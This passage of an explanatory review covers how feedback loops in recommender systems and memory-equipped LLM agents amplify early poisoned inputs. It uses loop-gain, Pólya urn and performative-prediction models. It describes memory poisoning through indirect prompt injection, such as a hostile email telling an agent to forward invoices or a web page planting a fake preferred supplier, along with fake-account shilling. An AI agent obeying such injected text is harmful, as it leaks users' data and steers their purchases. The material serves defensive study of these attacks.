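# How feedback loops in AI memory and recommendation systems amplify early poisoned inputs

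## What are these loops, and what does poisoning one mean?

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data that shape its later outputs. Recommender systems, which choose the products, songs or videos a website shows each visitor, contain such a loop because they learn from clicks on the items they chose to show. AI agents with long-term memory contain one too. An agent here is a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text, combined with tools that let it search the web, read email or place orders. When an agent keeps records of finished tasks and consults them for new ones, its past actions become part of the information it uses to decide what to do next.

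Poisoning such a loop means deliberately putting a false or hostile item into that evidence. A single item may lead the system to generate further evidence in its favour, which can remain after the adversary stops, whereas without a loop the damage would depend mostly on how many such items the adversary could supply. But some poisoned items go unused, and others are outweighed by later, genuine data.

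### The recommender's cycle

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides the cycle into three stages: users produce data, a model learns from it, and the model's recommendations go back to the users. In an online shop, the cycle runs roughly as follows.

1. The model gives every item a score for every user. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, write this score as $R(u,i,t)$, the estimated relevance of item $i$ to user $u$ at time $t$. The shop displays the $k$ items with the highest scores, the "top-k" list.
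2. The user sees the list and clicks on or buys some of the items.
3. The shop logs those clicks and purchases.
4. From time to time the operator retrains the model on the log. The scores change, and so do the lists that users see next.

Most of what enters the log is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour from which the system infers a preference. Star ratings are explicit feedback. As *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) notes, a rating can express liking or disliking, whereas system designers usually read implicit feedback as positive. A click counts in an item's favour even if the user clicked by mistake and left at once. A missing click is harder to interpret because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the user may never have seen the item. If a shop has 10,000 products and shows ten, the other 9,990 get no clicks from that page, however good they are.

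Early data can affect this process for a long time. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes systems that retrain from scratch at each step on all the data observed so far, so clicks from the first week are still used in the fiftieth. Even if an operator trained only on the last month's clicks, those clicks would partly reflect the lists that older clicks had helped to produce.

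Users also find items for themselves. In the model of Barlacchi and colleagues, a user picks from the recommended list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses from items they already know about. These other choices still depend partly on other users, because 40% of the known items come from those most popular with all users. Another 40% come from the user's own history, and 20% are unfamiliar.

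### The agent's cycle

An agent with memory can change its behaviour while the LLM inside it stays the same. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents whose model parameters, the numbers set by training, remain fixed. These agents adapt only through the experience available to them and how they use it. The agent receives a task, retrieves memories that seem relevant, acts, and writes a new record.

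Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, express the cycle in two equations. Let $x_t$ be the user's request in session $t$, and $M_{t-1}$ the memory as the previous session left it. Retrieval produces the context

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

which the system puts in front of the LLM along with the request. After the session, with $\tau_t$ standing for everything that happened in it, the memory becomes

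$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t).$$

Here $\rho$ is whatever procedure the system uses to search its memory, and $U$ is whatever procedure it uses to write to it. The two equations form a loop because $c_t$ influences what the agent does in $\tau_t$, and $\tau_t$ goes into the memory from which the next context comes. Write-back means storing the record of a finished task, including anything in it that earlier memories influenced.

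Retrieval usually works by similarity. A text encoder, which is a separate and smaller model, converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with related meanings near one another. For two embeddings $a$ and $b$ the system can compute the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lies near 0 when they have little in common. In the design that Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, take as typical, the agent compares the new request with the requests in its stored records, selects the $K$ closest, and uses them as worked examples. None of this tests whether a record is true. A false record about buying envelopes matches a request for envelopes just as well as an accurate one. Some systems also weigh a record's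 age or importance, but those are not tests of truth either.

Agents store different kinds of content. The simplest is the raw history of the request, the agent's steps, the tool results and the answer. Other systems extract separate facts ("the office closes at five"), compress a long history into a summary, or derive a general rule from several tasks. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) arranges these methods in three stages: storage, which preserves the history faithfully; reflection, which corrects the records; and experience, which produces general strategies. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts memory by purpose into factual memory, experiential memory (what the agent learned by doing tasks) and working memory, which serves the current task. It also stresses that stored content changes after the first write, because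 software may merge entries, settle conflicts between them or discard those of little use.

These forms go wrong in different ways. A raw history preserves what happened, including the agent's mistakes. An extracted fact is shorter and easier to find, but it can lose the context that would have made a reader doubt it. For example, "a web page claims that the office closes at five" can become "the office closes at five". An error in a rule can spread further, because the agent will apply the rule to tasks unlike the ones it came from.

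### How a poisoned item gets in

A poisoned input is a record, rating, click or document that an adversary places or alters to steer later outputs. In recommender systems, the classic method is to create fake accounts, a practice known as shilling or profile injection. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes how these accounts supply ratings, reviews or likes that raise or lower the standing of a chosen item. The adversary never alters the model directly, but the operator changes it by retraining on the poisoned data.

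Memory poisoning means getting a poisoned item into an agent's long-term memory, and here too the adversary can work from outside. The adversary usually does this through indirect prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced that term for instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads while doing a task for someone else. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to the technique: a user with a legitimate task, an agent acting for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The outside source has no right to direct the agent, but it can, because the LLM receives the user's instructions and the outside text as one stream of words, with no reliable boundary between them.

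An agent can read a hostile page without saving anything from it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to save something, or a standing policy in its configuration to keep whatever looks relevant. The software may compress a long history when the session ends or the available space runs out. The agent may also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first channel depends on an explicit command to save. In the other three, the model judges what to keep, so a plausible false statement can be saved without looking like an instruction. The paper also lists real incidents involving Gemini, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock.

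Shared memory is another route, because one person or agent can write an entry that another later retrieves. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes content spreading from agent to agent, and from one user's records into those of a whole organisation. The person whose task goes wrong may therefore have had no contact with the hostile source.

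### Why one injection is not yet a loop

An indirect prompt injection can do harm in a single session, without any feedback across tasks. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents the user's wishes and tells the agent to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice. Its earlier steps can influence later ones within that task, but the next task starts from a clean context, so the adversary can't get a second invoice unless the agent reads the hostile text again. If an agent stores the instruction in memory as a user preference, it may leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

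A larger context window (the amount of text an LLM can take in at once) does not by itself produce this effect. Lin and colleagues note that a larger window improves recall within a session, but its contents do not carry over to the next.

A stored poisoned note creates a feedback loop only when the agent writes to memory under the note's influence, a step called write-back. If the agent only reads the note, the note keeps influencing the agent, but the agent's actions don't change the memory.

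### One false note and three later tasks

In an invented example, an office agent orders supplies for a company. While checking delivery times, it reads a web page that an adversary has altered and saves a note that a merchant called Norvik is the company's "preferred" supplier, although nobody at the company ever said so.

In the first task after the note is stored, the agent has to order printer paper. It retrieves the note and buys from Norvik, but saves only the delivery date, so its memory still contains just one poisoned record. In this pattern, called persistence, the original poisoned item stays in memory and the agent keeps retrieving it.

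Next the office manager asks for envelopes. The agent follows the note again, and write-back stores a fuller account: the agent bought the envelopes from Norvik, the preferred supplier, and the order went through. The false claim now appears in a record the adversary did not write. This is propagation, the appearance of poisoned content in new or rewritten records. The envelope record is a descendant of the original note.

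The third task is an order for toner. Retrieval returns both records, which look like two separate pieces of support although one derives from the other. The agent skips the price comparison. It stores a record of the toner order, again naming Norvik as preferred, and also derives a rule from its recent orders that office supplies should come from Norvik. There are now four poisoned records, up from one after the first task and two after the second. Amplification is this kind of growth over time, whether in the number of copies of a poisoned item, its exposure (how often the system places it before the agent or shows it to users) or its effect. Here the number of copies has grown, and so has its effect, because the new rule covers all office supplies.

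The three do not always occur together. If the memory software merged each new order into the existing note, it would rewrite the false claim after every task but still hold only one copy, so the claim would propagate without growing in number. Or the original note might expire while notes derived from it remained in use. Whether the number of poisoned records rises or falls depends largely on the loop gain, the average number of new poisoned records that one poisoned record causes while it is stored.

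Researchers use these terms somewhat differently. Yang and colleagues use "persistence" and "propagation" in the senses given here. Wang and colleagues say "propagation" when an agent reuses an existing error, and "error reproduction" when the error reappears in a newly written rule or summary. Their distinction helps show that the agent in the Norvik case could derive the same rule from the order history alone, without the false note in view, because the history shows one order after another going to Norvik.

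The same terms apply to the recommender. Fake ratings persist as long as they remain in the log. When they push a product up the list and a real customer buys it there, that purchase is a descendant of the fake ratings. The purchase is genuine, but it doesn't show whether the customer would have chosen the product from a list unaffected by fake ratings. If such purchases push the product even higher, the loop is amplifying the manipulation.

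### Positive and negative feedback

Feedback is "positive" when a change leads to further change in the same direction, whether or not the result is beneficial. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the standard case: a recommender promotes an item, people buy it more as a result, and the system treats the extra purchases as a sign of quality and recommends the item even more often. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) uses a much stricter definition. It represents a user's interests as a list of numbers, one for each item, and counts feedback as positive only if the magnitude of that list (the square root of the sum of the squares) grows without limit. Under this definition, a recommender may never develop positive feedback, and the paper identifies kinds of random variation in users' interests that prevent it.

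Negative feedback works against a change. Suppose Norvik's toner leaks, the manager complains, and the agent stores the complaint. The next search for a supplier may return the complaint alongside the false note. The agent then has a reason to look elsewhere, which it got only by following the note. A shop can correct itself in the same way. Prominent placement puts a poor product in front of more customers, and if the shop counts returns or ignored offers against the product, its score falls.

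Some memory systems are designed to make such corrections. The reflection stage that Luo and colleagues describe includes methods that revise stored records based on what happened in the outside world. These methods can help only when the harm shows up in the outcome, as it does when toner leaks. If Norvik delivers good toner on time but charges a tenth more than the going price, nobody complains, and a review that checks only whether the order arrived will count the purchase as a success.

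## When does a loop amplify a poisoned item, and why does being early help it?

The false note about Norvik turned into four poisoned records within three tasks. An agent with slightly different habits might have placed the same orders, saved only the delivery dates and deleted the note a month later. Three simple models help to predict which of these happens. The loop gain is the number of new poisoned records that each poisoned record produces, like the number of people each infected person infects. The Pólya urn follows the poisoned share of a memory in which benign records multiply too. Performative prediction describes an operator who keeps retraining a model on data that the model's own predictions have changed. The three models lead to different conclusions about timing, mostly because each leaves out something that another includes.

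### Loop gain

The loop gain $R$ is a product of four quantities:

$$R = T \times p_{\text{retrieve}} \times p_{\text{influence}} \times p_{\text{write}}.$$

$T$ is the number of tasks the agent performs before the record disappears. The other three are the chance that a task retrieves the record, the chance that a retrieved record changes what the agent does, and the chance that the agent then stores a new record with the false content in it. (They correspond roughly to the stages of exposure, generation and admission through which an agent's own errors return.)

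As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the Norvik note stays in memory for 50 tasks, each task has a 10% chance of retrieving it, a retrieved note sways the agent 25% of the time, and 40% of the swayed tasks leave a new poisoned record. Then

$$R = 50 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.5.$$

The original note causes half a new record on average, each new record causes another half, and the expected total is

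$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.5} = 2.$$

So the loop turns the adversary's single record into two and then stops adding more. If the chance of influence rises to 60%, perhaps because the operator has told the agent to respect stored preferences, $R$ becomes 1.2. The expected number of records then grows by 20% each generation, reaching about 6 in the tenth and 38 in the twentieth. This growth can continue until the copies start competing with one another for the top-k places.

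These are averages, and a single note can easily do worse. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, analyse the spread as a Galton–Watson process, a standard model of family lines and epidemics in which every individual independently has a random number of offspring. They study coding agents that write small programs called skills, store them in a library and imitate retrieved skills when writing new ones. If $Z_0$ poisoned skills exist at the start, the expected number after $t$ generations is $Z_0R^t$. When $R$ is below 1, the chance that any remain is at most $Z_0R^t$, which shrinks towards zero. When $R$ is above 1, one record's line still dies out with probability $\eta$, the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

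$$\eta = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \Pr(\text{the record has } k \text{ offspring})\,\eta^k.$$

In the invented example with $R = 1.2$, each of the 50 tasks has a 2.4% chance of producing a copy. The equation gives $\eta \approx 0.68$, so about two thirds of such notes would vanish even though the loop gain favours growth. The chance that five independent notes would all vanish is only about 15%. A line is most likely to die out at the beginning, while it consists of one or two records.

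Wu and colleagues also compared the theory with data from six LLMs. They calculated a predicted growth factor by multiplying the number of times per round that tasks retrieve a poisoned skill, the chance that the agent reproduces its harmful pattern, and the fraction of new skills that survive when the library replaces old entries. This factor ranged from 1.30 to 7.33, so it predicted growth for all six. They then removed the skills they had planted and tracked the agents for five rounds. The share of tasks in which the agent wrote a new poisoned skill grew for only two of the LLMs, with measured growth factors of 0.46 to 1.15 per round across the six. Wu and colleagues describe the predictions as roughly ten times too high, although the ratios of predicted to measured growth in their results range from about 1.5 to 12.

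They had measured how often tasks would retrieve each poisoned skill by adding it to the original library on its own. In the real runs, the copies accumulated and crowded one another out of the top-k results, and the agent's many harmless new skills may have crowded them out too. For example, the formula predicted that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's poisoned skills would multiply by 5.5 each round, but once the planted skills were gone, the agent retrieved no poisoned descendants in 765 opportunities. Reluctance to copy doesn't explain the failures, because the four LLMs that did retrieve descendants copied them at least as readily as the planted originals.

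$R$ therefore depends on what else is in the memory, which is one reason being early helps. Suppose a search returns five records and every record is equally likely to match. A given record then comes back in a quarter of searches if the memory holds 20 records, and in one in forty if it holds 200. With the other figures as in the first example, $R$ would be 1.25 in the small memory and 0.125 in the large one, if the memory stayed the same size throughout. Wu and colleagues found a milder effect in the same direction. When they kept eight planted skills and cut the number of benign ones from 232 to 64, the share of tasks in which the agent wrote a poisoned skill rose from 41.8% to 60.1%. The planted skills had already reached the agent's context in most tasks, so removing benign skills had less room to increase their retrieval than in the invented example.

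A poisoned item competes mainly with other items on the same subject. If an agent has no other notes about suppliers, a false supplier note is "early" even after two years of use, and ten thousand notes about meetings do little to protect against it.

Loop gain also doesn't measure the harm a poisoned entry does by persistence alone, because $R$ is zero in that case. Yang and colleagues include this harm by counting the later sessions that retrieve any poisoned entry. They sort those sessions by whether the agent received the original entry, a later one, or both.

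### The Pólya urn

An agent that copies its records also copies the benign ones, so the number of poisoned records can rise without their share rising. The Pólya urn is the simplest model of this. The urn starts with one poisoned and $b$ benign records, and each step draws one at random and returns it with a copy. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007), George Pólya introduced the model to describe the spread of infectious disease, among other things. In an online shop, the equivalent rule would give each new click to a product with a probability equal to its share of past clicks.

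It seems obvious that the poisoned share should tend to rise in such an urn, since every copy makes the next one more likely. In fact its expected value never changes. If the urn holds $r$ poisoned records out of $N$, the next copy is poisoned with probability $r/N$, so the expected share after the draw is

$$\frac{r + r/N}{N+1} = \frac{r(N+1)/N}{N+1} = \frac{r}{N}.$$

The benign records have the same advantage in proportion to their number, and on average the two effects cancel. But the loop makes a random result persist. In any one run, the share settles because each further copy is a smaller part of a growing urn, but it settles at a different level in each run. That level exactly follows the Beta distribution with parameters 1 and $b$, so the chance of ending above a share $x$ is $(1-x)^b$.

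The chance that poisoned records end up as a majority is therefore $0.5^b$, which is 50% with one benign record in the urn at the start and about 0.2% with nine. With nine, the average final poisoned share is 10%, equal to the starting share, but the typical run ends lower. Half of all runs end below 7.4%, while 13% end above 20%. The average stays at 10% because of a small number of runs in which poisoned records happened to be drawn often in the first few draws.

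Early entry thus has two effects. A single poisoned record starts with a larger share among nine benign records than among ninety-nine. The outcome also varies more when the urn is small. With one poisoned record and nine benign ones, the average outcome is 10%, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically stray from the average, is 9 percentage points. With ten poisoned records and 90 benign ones, the average is still 10%, but the standard deviation is 3 points. An adversary who comes late can reach the same average with ten times as many records, but the result is much less likely to land far above or below it.

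Pemantle also explains that the probability of any series of draws from the urn depends only on how many draws of each kind it contains, not on their order. The series is statistically identical to flips of a biased coin whose bias somebody picked at random beforehand. An office manager who sees 80% of past orders going to Norvik therefore can't tell from the order history whether Norvik was the better supplier or just luckier. Only information from outside the loop, such as an independent price comparison, would settle it.

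The number of records added per reuse also matters. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the convergence result for any positive starting amounts and any positive number of balls added per draw. Suppose one record in ten is poisoned, and each reuse of a record adds three records instead of one, such as a history, a summary and a rule. The average poisoned share stays the same, but the chance that poisoned records become a majority rises from 0.2% to about 3%, because the first few draws now change the urn more.

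The urn model leaves out evidence from outside the loop. In a variant named after Bernard Friedman, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour, and the long-run share no longer depends on the starting mix or on luck. Pemantle gives an example in which each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, and the shares still end up equal. The effect of early poison should likewise fade eventually in an agent that regularly receives honest records from outside its own history.

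But the poisoned share may fall slowly. Suppose nine out of ten new records are copies made as in the urn, and the tenth is always an honest record from outside. The expected poisoned share then falls in proportion to $N^{-0.1}$, where $N$ is the number of records. To halve it, the memory must grow about a thousandfold, for example from 10 records to about 10,000. If half of the new records come from outside, the memory only needs to grow fourfold.

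The urn also never deletes anything. If a memory has room for only ten records, one of them poisoned, and each new copy overwrites a record at random, the expected poisoned share still stays at 10%. But the random swings in the actual share don't shrink over time, so eventually all ten records are poisoned or none are. For the average to stay at 10%, the poison must take over the whole memory 10% of the time. In the urn that keeps everything, it has only a 0.2% chance of reaching even a majority.

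### When a lead counts for more than its size

A type's chance of being copied can also grow faster or slower than its number of records. Suppose a type with $n$ records gets the next copy with probability proportional to $n^p$. The Pólya urn is the case $p=1$, where a type that leads by two records to one gets the next copy with probability $2/3$. With $p=2$, that probability rises to $4/5$. Oliveira describes three possible results in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*. If $p$ is below 1, the types end up with equal shares. If $p$ equals 1, the shares settle at random levels. If $p$ is above 1, one type receives every new copy from some point onwards.

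The proof of the takeover, which goes back to the mathematician Herman Rubin, is short enough to give here. Imagine that each type has its own alarm clock, and every ring adds a record of that type. While a type has $n$ records, the wait for its next ring is random, with an exponential distribution and an average of $1/n^p$. It is a property of such waits that the chance of ringing first is exactly in proportion to $n^p$, so the clocks reproduce the copying rule. Now add up all the waits of one type. For $p=2$ and a start from one record, the average total is

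$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots \approx 1.64.$$

Both types would reach an infinite number of records in a finite time, but one gets there first. At that moment the other has only finitely many records, and it will never get another. For $p=1$, the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without bound, so neither type can reach an infinite number of records in a finite time.

In this calculation, a head start helps because almost all the delay lies in the first few copies. A type that begins with one record has an average total wait of 1.64, of which 1.00 is the wait for the first copy. For a type that begins with nine records, the average is only 0.12. An adversary who supplies the first few copies therefore removes most of the delay.

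However, faster-than-proportional copying makes a poisoned minority less likely to be copied, because it favors whichever side is ahead. With $p=2$, one poisoned record against nine benign ones gets the next copy with probability $1/82$, about 1.2%, compared with 10% in the Pólya urn. When both sides start level, each takes over in half of all runs, so the average poisoned share remains one half even though each run ends with one side holding nearly all the records.

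The better option does not necessarily win. Pemantle describes how the economist W. Brian Arthur used urns of this kind to explain why one technology displaces another, as VHS displaced Betamax. Pemantle notes that an inferior product can take the whole market if it gets ahead early, and traces the term "lock-in" chiefly to such economic models. If the honest item is modestly better than the poisoned one, the tipping point shifts, but either item can still end up dominant.

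How soon the leader becomes safe depends on $p$ and on the number of records. Oliveira shows that in a large system with two types, one that holds 52% of the records will very probably never fall to 51%. But such a leader can take a long time to emerge. The chance that the eventual loser still has a sizeable share after $n$ records falls in proportion to $n^{1-p}$. For $p=2$, this chance halves whenever the number of records doubles, but for $p=1.1$, halving it takes about a thousandfold increase in records. A follow-up paper, *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback*, finds that the trailing type's chance of ever taking the lead shrinks as the system grows. It also finds that when $p$ is between one half and 1, one type eventually gains a lead in absolute numbers that it never loses, although the shares even out. In that range, a permanent lead is harmless unless the system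 shows only the leader.

That exception matters because real systems use rankings. Shops don't square their click counts, but a top-ten list leaves out the eleventh product completely, however close its score is. Suppose each displayed product gains five clicks a day from its placement. On the first day, one fake click may be enough to lift a product from eleventh place to tenth. After a hundred days off the list, the same product is about 500 clicks behind, so an attacker needs far more fake clicks to get it listed. Experiments on early votes and downloads test whether human readers and listeners produce a similar effect.

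Agents that compare several retrieved records can have a tipping point too. Pemantle analyses an urn in which each step draws three balls, returning each before the next draw, and adds one ball of the majority colour. If the poisoned share is $x$, the next record is poisoned with probability

$$f(x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

At $x=0.10$ this is 0.028, so taking a majority protects the agent. At $x=0.60$ it is 0.648, so taking a majority makes the poisoning worse. The tipping point is one half, and the share always ends at 0 or 1. An agent that retrieves its top-k records and does what most of them suggest behaves somewhat like this, except that it selects records by similarity, not at random. A few poisoned records that closely match the request can therefore form a majority of what it reads, even when they are a tiny fraction of the memory.

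All of this assumes that the types compete in every draw. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) studies colours that compete only in some draws, and notes that Rubin's construction need not apply to them. Products in a shop's lists also compete only some of the time. A kettle competes with other kettles, sometimes with toasters, and hardly ever with novels. A takeover of one product page is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the shop.

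### Retraining that loses its starting point

The urns have a history that never goes away, since every old record remains available for copying. Performative prediction starts from nearly the opposite assumption. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. Their example is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes those borrowers more likely to default. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once the operator uses it. The operator then retrains on those data:

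$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The next model is the one with the lowest average error, measured by a loss function $\ell$, on the data the current model produced. A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model.

Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure movement of the data by the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change as either the data or the parameters change. The convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, meaning how firmly it pulls the parameters towards a single best fit. For any two starting models,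 one retraining multiplies the distance between them by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

this factor is below 1, and repeated retraining reaches the same stable model from every start. A poisoned first model then has no lasting effect. With a factor of 0.5, at most a thousandth of the initial distortion is left after ten rounds. With a factor of 0.9, about a third may be left, and reducing it to 1% can take 44 rounds.

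The paper gives an example with a biased coin, which is adapted here to customers. Customers belong to two groups, $X=+1$ and $X=-1$, and buy with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is the real difference in taste, $\theta$ is the difference the model predicts, and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly predictions affect purchases. Retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$. Suppose $\mu = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and fake purchases have pushed the first model to $\theta = 1$. The next five models have $\theta$ equal to 0.400, 0.220, 0.166, 0.150 and 0.145. Without the fake purchases, starting from $\theta = 0$, the values are 0.100, 0.130, 0.139, 0.142 and 0.143. Both sequences approach $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) \approx 0.143$.

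The loop in this example still amplifies the real difference in taste. The final value is 43% higher than that difference, and the formula $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ has the same form as the total $1/(1-R)$ for a loop gain below 1. Honest customers keep supplying the difference, whereas the fake purchases happened once and their effect fades. If an adversary kept buying, the loop would keep amplifying their purchases too.

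When the condition fails, retraining can behave in several ways. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever $\theta$ is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. No stable model exists, and retraining jumps between 1 and 0 forever. If the rule is reversed, so that a high prediction brings about a high outcome, both 0 and 1 are stable. A first model at 0.6 then moves to 1 and stays there, while a first model at 0.4 moves to 0. A small early distortion can therefore determine the final model, much as in the urns with $p$ above 1.

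A shop that displays a product only if its predicted appeal exceeds a threshold resembles the reversed case. A tiny change in the score can switch all the product's exposure on or off, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the jump. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also stresses how quickly a system can destabilise when the data respond discontinuously to the model. The jumps may average out across many customers with different scores, in which case the condition could hold for the shop as a whole even though it fails for each customer's list.

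Violating the condition does not by itself prove that early poison will last. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the theorem no longer guarantees convergence if the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex, or if the data respond too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues construct failures for each missing assumption, but these are selected worst cases. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the assumption about how the data respond and obtains convergence even for losses that are not convex in the parameters, as is generally the case for neural networks. With finite data, Perdomo and colleagues can guarantee only that retraining ends up close to the stable model, and they need a stricter limit on $\varepsilon$ and enough new data in every round.

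Perdomo and colleagues leave out history, which is the most important omission for poisoning. They assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the operator uses it. That rules out lasting changes, such as customers forming habits or rivals going bankrupt. Their basic procedure also trains each model only on data from the latest one, while many shops keep their whole log. If the shop in the example pooled all rounds with equal weight, the model that began at $\theta=1$ would still be at 0.234 after five retrainings, compared with 0.145 when it used only the latest data. The distortion would continue to fade, but more and more slowly. An agent whose LLM never changes doesn't retrain at all, and its stored records are the kind of history their framework excludes, so a convergence theorem for retraining doesn't apply to them.

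### Lucky starts and average growth

People may call a poisoned item "amplified" when its average influence grows or when an early accident has become permanent. In the models, either can happen without the other. In the Pólya urn, the average share stays the same, but luck in the first draws has a permanent effect. In the example of the two customer groups, the loop enlarges a real difference, but the starting point loses its influence.

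The poisoned share can also grow in expectation when timing hardly matters. Suppose the agent is twice as likely to copy a given poisoned record as a given benign one, perhaps because the poisoned one is written as a general rule. Rubin's clocks then run twice as fast for each poisoned record, and the poisoned share approaches 100% from any start. One poisoned record that starts among nine benign ones draws level when there are roughly 80 of each kind. If it starts among 99, it draws level at nearly 10,000 of each. Arriving late therefore causes a long delay but does no other harm to the attack, provided the memory lasts long enough. If the agent were only 10% more likely to copy a poisoned record, even the one that started among nine would need about 30 billion copies to draw level, so in any real system only its head start, or lack of one, would matter.

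Timing therefore matters most when few honest records on the subject exist yet, when the system keeps its early data, and when a ranking or majority rule gives the leading item more than its proportional share. A large, steady supply of evidence from outside the loop counteracts all three conditions. Where such evidence is scarce, an early false record can remain influential even if its only advantage over the honest ones is that it arrived earlier.

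If the poison ends up dominant in a single run, the cause could be a lucky start or a systematic advantage. To tell which, researchers have to repeat the run many times from the same beginning and look at both the average and the spread. They also have to insert the same item later and compare the results, as tests of insertion time in agent memories attempt to do. The average alone can hide harm to individual agents. Suppose an adversary plants one record among ten in each of a thousand separate agents, all behaving like Pólya urns. The average poisoned share stays at one tenth, but about two of the agents will end up with mostly poisoned memories.

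## How do recommender systems amplify an early manipulated item?

Fake purchases can start a recommender's loop, but any further growth has to come from real customers.

### From fake clicks to genuine ones

Suppose a shop ranks desk lamps by the number of clicks they have received. A new lamp ranks twentieth and gets ten clicks a day. Its seller adds fifty clicks from fake accounts, and after the next retraining the lamp ranks fifth. Customers look at the top of a list more than the bottom, a tendency called position bias, so the lamp now gets more clicks although the lamp itself hasn't changed. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) gives the $n$-th place in a list a weight of $n^{-0.8}$, which approximates observed click rates. If clicks follow that rule, fifth place brings $4^{0.8} \approx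 3$ times as many as twentieth, and the lamp gets about thirty a day.

After three days, the twenty extra clicks a day add up to about sixty, more than the fifty fake ones. The extra clicks come from real people, so a search for fake accounts won't find them. If the shop deletes the fake accounts on the fourth day, the lamp still keeps the extra clicks.

Position bias mostly keeps the manipulated lamp in fifth place and does little to lift it higher. Fourth place brings about 20% more clicks than fifth, so the manipulated lamp can gain on the one above it only if customers find it more than 20% more attractive. The lamp in sixth place must likewise be about 16% more attractive than the manipulated one to keep pace with it. A seller who uses fake clicks to get a mediocre lamp to fifth place may therefore keep that place for a long time, but probably won't reach first place without more fake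 clicks.

Recommenders also tend to show a few popular items very often and ignore most of the rest, which is called popularity bias. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) reports that this bias can affect even users who have no interest in popular items. It works against the seller at first, because the lamp is unknown, but helps once the fake clicks have made the lamp look popular. Chen and colleagues also point to conformity bias, people's tendency to follow the majority, which can concentrate clicks on popular items even when the ranking doesn't favour them.

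Most large systems personalise their recommendations. Collaborative filtering, a common method, predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. Fake accounts in such a system add to the lamp's total and also link it to particular customers. If they buy the lamp together with a popular desk, the system may start recommending the lamp to real buyers of the desk.

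### Items with little data

A new item's score is easy to change because there is little genuine evidence to outweigh the fake. Suppose one lamp has four ratings that average three stars, and another has 400 ratings with the same average. Five fake five-star ratings raise the first lamp to 4.1 stars but the second only to 3.02. Systems that learn a numerical description of each item from its interactions have a similar weakness, because they would learn the first lamp's description from data that is more than half fake.

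Some systems also show new items before users have responded to them. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, the platform recommends the newest items at random until it has trained a model, and afterwards mixes new items into the recommended lists. Because the platform already shows new items, an adversary only has to influence how the system interprets the first responses to them.

A large change in an item's score may still leave it far from the top of the list. If a shop ranks by total purchases, five fake purchases barely raise the rank of a new lamp when competing lamps have thousands. A new item is therefore easiest to promote where the system ranks by averages, or where all the competing items are also new.

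### Loops without an attacker

Chaney and colleagues simulated what happens once people respond to the lists, with no attacker involved. Their platform has 100 users and adds ten new items at every step. At each step, every user picks one item they haven't picked before. The choice depends on the item's place in the list and on what the user already knows about its value to them. That value barely changes over time.

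The study compared six recommenders, including one that ranks items by popularity, one that recommends at random and an ideal one that recommends what each user would value most. Another uses matrix factorisation, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts a match by multiplying the two lists. In one schedule, users spend 50 steps without recommendations, then the platform trains its model once and makes recommendations for another 50 steps. In the other, the platform starts after ten steps and retrains at each of the next 90 on all the data so far.

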